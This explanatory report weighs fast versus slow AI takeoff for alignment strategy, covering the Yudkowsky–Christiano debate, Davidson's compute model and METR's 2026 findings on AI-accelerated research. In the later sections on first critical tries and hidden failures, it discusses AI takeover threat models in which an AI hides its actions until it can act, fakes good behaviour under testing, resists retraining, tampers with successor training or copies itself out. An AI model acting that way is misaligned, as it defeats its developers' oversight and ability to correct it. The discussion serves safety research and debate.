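# Should AI alignment strategy be planned for fast-takeoff or slow-takeoff worlds?

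## What fast and slow takeoff mean, and what Yudkowsky and Christiano disputed

Takeoff is the period between artificial intelligence (AI) of roughly human ability and AI that far exceeds humans in almost every field. People who work on AI safety disagree about how long that period will last. A fast takeoff lasts days to months. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, during which AI transforms the world before it surpasses people.

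The disagreement matters to safety researchers choosing what to work on, because they have to guess whether they will have years of near-human AI to learn from. If so, they can look for failures in systems too weak to do lasting harm and apply the lessons to stronger ones. Otherwise, most of the work has to be right before the first critical try, the first time a system could take over if it were misaligned. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander argues that the slower the takeoff someone expects, the less they should worry about settling every technical detail in advance and the more they should build the capacity to steer governments and companies.

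AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It includes checking that a system has those goals, which gets harder once the system is capable enough to hide what it is doing.

### Timelines, speed, continuity, and where change appears

Arguments about takeoff often mix up four separate matters, two of which are timelines and speed. Timelines are forecasts of when a given level of AI arrives. Speed is how fast things change after that, and an early arrival doesn't have to mean fast change. Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) within a few years but expect it to change the physical world very slowly.

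Progress is continuous if there are no large jumps in capability between one system and the next, but continuous progress can still be fast. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. In the model he was discussing, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, without a sudden jump.

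The fast and slow views also differ on where change shows first. On the fast view that Cotra describes, AI takes over AI research itself, and software inside the laboratories becomes vastly superhuman within months while batteries, materials and spacecraft improve little. Centuries' worth of physical technology then follow in months or less. On the slow view, AI cannot speed up its own development that much until machines have also automated the physical side of it, such as making chips, so outsiders would see the change coming. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the speed of capability gain and the speed of diffusion through society as separate disputes.

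In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Yudkowsky thought it could, and called the event "foom". Hanson expected smoother progress, spread over many projects and specialised domains. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, his slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A three-month takeoff, which this report counts as fast, would therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

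### Christiano's output test

Durations like these are hard to apply because nobody agrees on when takeoff starts or ends. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test instead in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which became the standard statement of the slow view. By his test, takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast.

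Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth. At roughly the current rate of 3%, it takes more than two decades. So even the "slow" outcome involves faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

A worked example in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little calm the word promises. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is simply human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. Setting human output at a constant 100 gives these figures:

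| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. The first one-year doubling comes only after that, so the takeoff counts as slow, even though AI goes from about 1% of the economy to three quarters of it in five years. If AI output grew much faster than threefold a year, the takeoff would not count as slow.

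The table also shows why Christiano says a slow takeoff means more AI impact earlier. Both sides expect explosive growth eventually, but Christiano thinks that in the years just before it, AI will already be powerful enough to drive growth of, say, 50% a year. Yudkowsky thinks "earlier" is misleading, because people who hold the slow view usually expect the big effects at a later date than he does. Those effects come earlier only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. He also rejects the picture of fast takeoff as a sudden boom in output, and expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI kills everyone.

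### The exchange of 2021

Yudkowsky made these objections in September 2021, in a chat log that MIRI later published (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He goes through the 2018 essay passage by passage, then debates it live with Christiano. MIRI's index to the conversations summarises both positions (MIRI, 2021). Christiano held that systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already were the basic technology, and that developers would scale it up steadily over decades. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that the discovery would come as a surprise and lead very quickly to systems able to save or destroy the world.

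Christiano starts from the claim that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself. If the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build it first and profit from it. His argument relies on competition. In the follow-up conversations (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021), he says that giant jumps are rare where many people work on a problem and make steady progress, and that many people work on a problem when it is worth a lot of money. He expected people to be spending trillions of dollars in pursuit of every improvement by the time AI is close to transforming the world. An AI that could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day would therefore arrive years after one that could do it in a month, and the earlier system would already have reached overwhelming power.

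He applied the same reasoning to AI research. At some point AI makes the field twice as productive. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals keep halving, all the later doublings fit inside a single year, so this is an intelligence explosion too. Christiano claimed that on the way into this explosion, AI should overtake human researchers when it contributes about as much as they do, while its usefulness is doubling roughly once a year. He saw no reason for this to happen only once its usefulness was doubling every ten seconds.

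Yudkowsky granted that every breakthrough has precursors but denied that the precursors have proportionate effects. A nuclear pile in which each fission triggers on average 0.999 further fissions dies down, while one at 1.001 runs away, although the two are almost the same machine. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of the Flyer's speed. His main example was human evolution. He reckoned that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. A fairly small number of genetic changes separates the two species. Evolution had selected the human brain for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, yet that brain proved general enough to design nuclear plants without being rebuilt.

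An AI's strategy can also create thresholds. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that expects to hide only 95% of what it is doing has reason to behave well and wait, while one that is certain of hiding everything has reason to act. Its developers might see its abilities improve smoothly but its conduct change abruptly.

Christiano had answered the chimpanzee argument in advance. He argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, and that traits nobody is optimising can change suddenly. AI developers will be optimising for usefulness from the start, so usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky replied that this explains why AI progress might differ from human evolution without showing that it will. He added that human brains are still proof that in some possible designs a small change greatly increases general ability, and that developers could happen to find such a design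 before weaker systems have spread through the economy. Christiano's answer makes the jump from chimpanzee to human a poor guide to how steadily a competitive industry will progress, but it can't rule out that the industry will hit a similar threshold.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more about the economy than about the technology. Yudkowsky thought that law and bureaucracy hold output back much more than a shortage of cleverness does. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but then spend years getting permission to sell it. An AI company might be able to build a true self-driving car, but the world could end before regulators approved it. Output could then stay on trend almost until the world ended. Christiano thought this implausible for the whole world at once, and pointed to factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors as things that at least some countries would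 be willing to build. Christiano's test has a weakness because it measures takeoff by output. If Yudkowsky is right, it could register a fast takeoff even where AI itself had improved smoothly for years, because nobody was allowed to use it.

Yudkowsky chose EfficientZero as a counterexample from current research. The program learned to play Atari video games with far less practice than its predecessors, and one estimate put the gain at about fourfold. Christiano was not persuaded, because few people had worked on that benchmark and a fourfold gain in a year was not far from its recent rate of progress. He did agree that his view depends on transformative AI coming from a crowded, mainstream line of research, with far more work behind it than language models had in 2021. He said that a big commercial application that came from a clever idea in a neglected area of research would seriously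 challenge his view.

Christiano complained in return that Yudkowsky kept describing people with Christiano's views as surprised by events such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, yet made few forecasts of his own that events could contradict. The complaint is fair but limited, because a theory on which the decisive change comes late and without warning will predict little about the years before it, whether or not the theory is true.

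### How often technologies jump ahead of trend

Past technological trends provide a rough check on Christiano's premise that big jumps are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early an advance arrived. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. If a new device reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which counts as a jump of 95 years. Across 38 trends, the researchers found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of schedule. About a third of the trends (32%) contained at least one such jump, but the group had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so that figure is closer to an upper bound than to an average. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately reports big jumps in 12 of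 50 technologies and guesses that about 4 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

The cases are more instructive than the rate. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and in 1945 the first nuclear weapons had around 4,500 times its power. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that these weapons depended on a chain reaction with a critical mass, much as Yudkowsky's example suggests. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liners. Aircraft had been improving gradually for years, but the speed of crossing jumped only when their range reached some 1,600 miles and they could make the trip.

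Other findings favour Christiano. Jumps were much more common in single features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other kinds of measure. Even nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. The two AI trends in the sample were fairly smooth, though two trends are weak evidence. Chess programs never got ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018, and neither did AlexNet, the 2012 program known for its advance in image recognition. Overall, the study suggests that a large jump in AI would be unusual but not extraordinary, and it is far more relevant to whether progress will be continuous than to how fast it will be.

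### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano found one disagreement that events could settle within a few years. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to succeed at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six hard problems for secondary-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold.

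Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five problems, just enough for gold, and missed the much harder sixth. A commenter under Christiano's post later reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

Christiano calculated beforehand how much credit Yudkowsky would earn by winning the bet. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so a win would earn him one bit under the usual logarithmic scoring. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit. Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might move his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which more than doubles the odds. Yet he listed reasons for caution in the same post. Neither man had studied the question for long. Little money had gone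 into automated theorem proving, there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and the work had little economic value, so the bet did not test his claim about crowded and lucrative fields.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. The medal is therefore weak evidence of a jump in 2025, and better evidence that Christiano had underestimated how soon AI would become good at mathematics. Someone could make that mistake about timelines, and lose the bet, but still be right that progress is continuous.

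## How fast takeoff is likely to be: models and the evidence of 2026

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued largely from analogies, while Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate how fast takeoff would be.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. A task counts as automatable once firms could profitably reorganise the work around AI within a year if they made that a priority. At the 20% mark, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. His estimate stops at roughly human-level AI, and he guessed that going from there to superintelligence would take less than a year.

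The central quantity in the model is effective compute, the physical computation used to train a system multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with a tenth of the computation, effective compute has risen tenfold on the same chips. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets all raise the effective compute of the largest training run, and their growth rates add. The length of takeoff is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute it requires, divided by the number gained per year.

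The distance is how much more effective compute the 100% system needs than the 20% system. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he found anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he explains why the range is so wide. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and making an AI model three times bigger takes about ten times the training computation. If chimpanzees fall short of the 20% mark, the distance could be small. It could also be large, because AI's strengths are uneven and it might automate the tasks that suit it long before it can do the rest. People may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, most of it in farming, with methods that were far from able to automate everything.

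Takeoff speed depends heavily on whether AI helps with the research. In Davidson's full model, crossing the gap takes about 12 years with human effort alone, but about five years if AI takes over research tasks as it becomes able to do them. Davidson also ran the model many times with different inputs and got a median of about three years. Takeoff took 0.8 years or less in a tenth of the runs, and 12.5 years or more in another tenth.

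Three of Davidson's conclusions matter for strategy. First, he gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, even without jumps in progress. Second, he distinguished what AI can do from the effect it has. If AI is aligned, he expected firms and governments to take about ten years to hand over nearly all economic tasks to it, because of regulation, habit and justified caution. Misaligned AI might have little effect until it could seize power, and then a very sudden one. Third, he gave about a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it had added even $3 trillion a year to the economy. He thought people should deliberately slow progress from human-level AI to superintelligence.

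In the model, shorter timelines also imply a faster takeoff. Davidson assumed that training an AI capable of full automation with 2020 algorithms would take about 10^36 arithmetic operations. His median date for full automation was 2043, and he gave a 25% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. With an assumption of 10^31 operations, he would have put that chance at 40%. An AI that is easier to build arrives sooner, and developers can cross much of the remaining gap by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. So anyone who accepts the model and now expects human-level AI well before 2043 should also expect a faster takeoff than Davidson did in 2023.

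### When software progress feeds itself

In the 2023 model, chips and budgets grow alongside algorithms. Davidson now works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies a more extreme possibility, in which AI improves its own algorithms so quickly that it needs no new chips or data centres. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a conversation between Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, calls this a software intelligence explosion. It would be faster and harder to govern than one that had to wait for factories.

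Whether software progress accelerates depends on two opposing effects. Better software makes the AIs doing the research more productive, but each further improvement is harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

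Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling takes less time than the last, and tapers off if r is below 1, because each takes longer. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 24 months |
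| 1 | The same | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |

In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. Progress would fizzle out at the low end of that range and explode at the high end, while at 1.2 it would accelerate gently. With r just above 1, a single year would bring dramatic progress only if the first doubling were already very quick.

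The main objection is that AI research needs computing power as well as researchers. AI developers test ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers would still have to share the same chips. Forethought's discussion adds that some of the most important advances, such as the transformer (the design behind modern language models), show their value only at large scale. Researchers confined to small experiments might discard the next such idea because it looked useless. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, also expects limits. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become a superhuman engineer of large computing systems within a few years. He argues that this will make experiments far easier to run, but that the resulting models will not be dramatically different in kind and good ideas will be scarce.

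### What METR found at Anthropic

Until 2026 nobody outside the laboratories could say much about how far this feedback had gone. The public figures gave only a rough indication. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, argued in its *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents more than double each researcher's productivity.

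METR's own tests of public models support the same conclusion. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

The most direct evidence came on 5 November 2026, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which took no payment, had staff at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

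The main measure is an internal Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on this scale at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Either the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

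METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

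Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The redactions cover the reasons for the 80% guess, and the argument for an intelligence explosion depends mostly on that guess. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

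*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ordinary, public version of the index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's rate of progress did not roughly double until late 2025, so it may have got the same one-time gain a year later. The lower figure for all developers fits this explanation well.

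A new training method should raise the rate of progress once, while automated research should keep raising it. The data so far barely distinguish these two explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step up followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out. They do make continued acceleration more likely, but a few extra points on one company's index can't establish that the acceleration will compound.

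### How much a doubling implies

If METR is right about the cause, the boost to researchers must be much larger than a doubling. Cotra (2026) estimates its size in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, its speed rises with the square root of labour, so researchers need a boost of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times.

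The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra's result depends on weighting labour and experiments equally, and the required boost is smaller if labour matters more. People are also unreliable judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the assessment moved him strongly towards shorter timelines, because AI was better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster. It moved him only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, which he says requires three things: better AI must supply much more research labour, the extra labour must raise total research effort even if compute is short, and the extra effort must produce better AI.

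Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. Anthropic's experience bears on the second link. It is evidence against some economists' view that scarce compute would cancel out almost any gain in labour, because labour grew faster, compute did not, and progress still roughly doubled. But compute could become the constraint later, which Davidson always considered the more plausible version of the objection. The third link looks slightly stronger. Overall, he writes that it "still could go either way".

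This caution seems right, because Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed during the year METR studied, so the figure of 1.9 does not measure r. It shows that AI can speed up research while compute keeps growing at its usual pace. Davidson adds that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and he thinks society could not handle that pace either.

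### The forecasts that followed

The AI Futures Project, known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts the most. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that METR's findings imply that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in their most aggressive model. All of them now think AI will probably become a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35–65% chance that by the end of that year AI will also be able to automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

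The 2027 forecast rests on several estimates. Extending either the recent trend in AI's research judgement or Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated points to the second half of 2027. The full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. Extending the staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. These estimates are not independent, because most of them rely on data from one company over about a year.

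Christiano's forecast is striking because he wrote the standard case for slow takeoff. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers don't take precautions that would slow them down. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

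*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They mainly disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the probability above 50%, while Erdil puts it at 10–20%.

Erdil rejects the scenario in which a feedback loop produces something like ten years of AI progress in six months. In that scenario, developers have a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data that AI did not generate. Better AI has to use those resources so much more efficiently that it soon produces still better AI, and the loop has to continue through many tenfold improvements before it runs down. He does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in all of that. METR's figures give him some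 support, since the pace in the scenario is twenty times normal and Anthropic has reached about twice normal. Nobody has observed whether the loop would continue between those two speeds, or whether it would continue without a growing supply of chips.

He is not sceptical about AI progress in general. His median date for full automation is 2040, and he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

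Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. Erdil treats limited data as a constraint, but Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to remove it by finding ways for AI to learn from far less experience. That is possible, but it assumes that research will accelerate enough to overcome problems, such as limited data, that might prevent the acceleration.

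The forecasts are easy to misread as answers to a single question:

| Forecaster | Event | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% | Before 2028, without a substantial slowdown |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 | Within a year of November 2026, if developers do not slow down |
| Kokotajlo | An explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% | Before 2029, without a substantial slowdown |
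| Erdil | The same | 10–20% | Before 2029 |

Even Erdil's figure is high for an event this large. Patel reports that both men considered the gap between them fairly small and agreed that society needs a realistic plan either way.

### Continuous progress and a fast takeoff

Christiano's two positions are compatible. He argued in 2018 that weaker versions of transformative AI would come first and matter a great deal, and AI that speeds up research without being able to take it over is one such version. METR found in October 2026 that AI could not yet handle the most important parts of model training by itself. If superintelligence arrived within a year of that finding, progress would have been continuous, as Christiano expected, but takeoff would have lasted months, about as fast as Yudkowsky feared.

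People would also have had warning of it, though some much earlier than others. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as it ever was before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed a separate early warning threshold by July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

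The wider economy gives a weaker signal. In the interview with Christiano, Patel asked why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. One possible answer, based on Davidson's distinction between ability and effect, is that a laboratory can use a new model in its own research immediately, while other firms take years to reorganise around it. If so, world output, the measure Christiano proposed in 2018, would respond late, and the earliest evidence of a fast takeoff would be internal data of the kind that Anthropic redacted.

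## Whether alignment must succeed on the first try or can be corrected step by step

A takeoff lasting months would leave little time for trial and error, but MIRI's case that alignment has to work the first time does not rest on speed alone. Yudkowsky made this case in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Scientists usually solve hard problems by failing many times and learning from each failure, and Yudkowsky thinks they could align a superintelligence that way too, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But nobody can retry after a failure that kills everyone. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but they have to apply those lessons correctly on the first critical try. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks developers are not on course to achieve even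 that.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same case for general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, which a commenter quotes under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, divides history into Before, when no AI is able to kill its makers or resist correction, and After, when one is. In this account, developers have to align AI Before, and the alignment has to hold After. A review on the legal and security site Lawfare objects that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

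Supporters of iterative alignment put most of their hope in that earlier period. Christiano expects experiments on weaker systems to teach researchers a great deal, although his own theoretical work, now at the Alignment Research Center, concentrates on cases where almost everything goes wrong. Redwood Research, a non-profit, designs safeguards meant to work even if an AI is misaligned. OpenAI argued in 2023 for releasing steadily stronger systems so that developers and society could adapt, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that short timelines with a slow takeoff seemed the safest combination. The same year, Anthropic described a portfolio of research for worlds where alignment is easy, hard or close to impossible. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan assumes approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not jump while inputs such as computing power grow gradually.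 *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a review by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reports that iterative deployment is still the main account inside the laboratories of how AI will be made safe.

### One critical try in a slow takeoff

Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he complains that Yudkowsky often slides from that claim to the separate claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. *AGI Ruin* does allow for such learning. The two disagree about how much people will learn this way and whether it will be enough.

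Even a slow takeoff can have a first critical try. Suppose AI ability rises by one point a month for twenty years, and a misaligned system becomes able to take over at 200 points. At 199 points it might do serious damage, but people could still shut it down and learn from it, which they might not be able to do at 200. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* imagines this happening with successive OpenAI models. Several in a row seem harmless and the safety methods seem to work, until an ordinary improvement produces a model that passes its tests by deception, tampers with the training of later models and copies itself elsewhere.

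The ability to fix mistakes can also be lost. In May 2026 Yudkowsky illustrated this with Viking 1, a NASA Mars lander designed to accept software updates by radio. In 1982, after it had worked on Mars for six years, its engineers sent an update to protect the battery, which accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. An AI that resists retraining would similarly disable its developers' means of correcting it.

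A slow takeoff could increase the number of attempts at alignment where failure would be catastrophic. *AGI Ruin* predicts that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If ten successive systems each had an independent 5% risk of takeover, the chance of avoiding a takeover altogether would be about 60%.

Critics doubt that the danger arrives at a single point. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, with greater rewards on each rung until the top one explodes and kills everyone. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* replies that experience with AI so far does not look like that, and that the book dwells on accidents in reactors and spacecraft without mentioning the reactors and spacecraft that worked. Christiano adds that the point at which an AI could overpower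 humanity depends on what other AI systems and defences exist. He expects other AI systems to have transformed research before any one system could overpower humanity with exotic technology. Aligned systems could strengthen defences and use up the opportunities that a misaligned AI would need.

Defending AI systems could make takeover much harder, but only if enough of them are aligned. *AGI Ruin* warns that sufficiently advanced AIs might cooperate with one another and exclude humans. A successful takeover would still be irreversible. The main advantage of a slow takeoff is that developers get more practice first, which is valuable only if what they learn still applies.

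### Whether the lessons carry over

MIRI expects many lessons to stop applying just when people need them. Soares fears what he calls a "sharp left turn," in which an AI's abilities begin to work across many new domains but its alignment does not extend to them.

*AGI Ruin* explains why an AI might become more capable without remaining aligned. When an AI's false beliefs lead to wrong predictions, training corrects those beliefs. Nothing equally reliable corrects an AI whose goals match what its developers want in every case they test but differ elsewhere. Training therefore pushes capable systems towards the same accurate beliefs about the world but allows them to have many different goals. Yudkowsky's example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and human desires still helped people do that fairly well after they invented farming. Then, during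 a short period of rapid technological progress, people invented contraception, and many began to satisfy those desires without having children.

Some problems may also be impossible to observe early. For example, developers cannot see how an AI would act on a real opportunity to overthrow them until it has one. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that if the tendency to fake good behaviour appears about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, about half of the problems will first appear in systems that may already be faking good behaviour.

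Christiano answers that developers keep training a system as its ability rises, so alignment never has to hold across a huge jump in ability in a single step. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. If humans had been carefully bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he thinks those traits could plausibly have held up far beyond present human ability. Researchers can also study deception in advance, and if they solve it, they will be able to see the problems it would have hidden.

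Events since 2022 have supported Christiano's view more than Yudkowsky's on this point. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* notes that methods that worked on GPT-3 never had to carry over directly to GPT-5.4. They only had to carry over from one recent model to the next, and developers could then revise them. No sharp gain of the kind Yudkowsky described had occurred, although AI was already doing much of the work in AI research. The reviewer also points out that current agents usually accept new instructions halfway through a task, whereas *AGI Ruin* argues that willingness to be corrected conflicts with the logic of pursuing a goal.

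Developing AI in small steps addresses the worry that an AI's way of thinking will change beyond recognition between versions, but it is less helpful when the AI's circumstances change. A modest gain in ability could turn a hopeless takeover attempt into a promising one, and nobody has been able to observe how an AI behaves when it has a real chance of success. Yudkowsky compares relying on its earlier behavior to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

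Even continuous progress could be too fast for developers to keep up with. If understanding a new model takes six months and a successor arrives every three, developers will always be working with lessons from at least two models ago.

### Failures that nobody sees

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that iteration can make the remaining problems harder to find. Developers retrain a model when they notice it misbehaving, so the problems left after training are the ones they didn't notice. After many rounds of this, a system may look very well behaved but still have hidden problems. *AGI Ruin* similarly argues that training a model against a tool that detects bad intentions inside it partly removes those intentions and partly selects for ones the tool cannot detect.

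Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, is more hopeful about a slow takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, he expects many alignment problems to show up first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and expects industry to work on them. He replies to Wentworth that users also run into problems that developers missed in testing, and that small disasters expose others.

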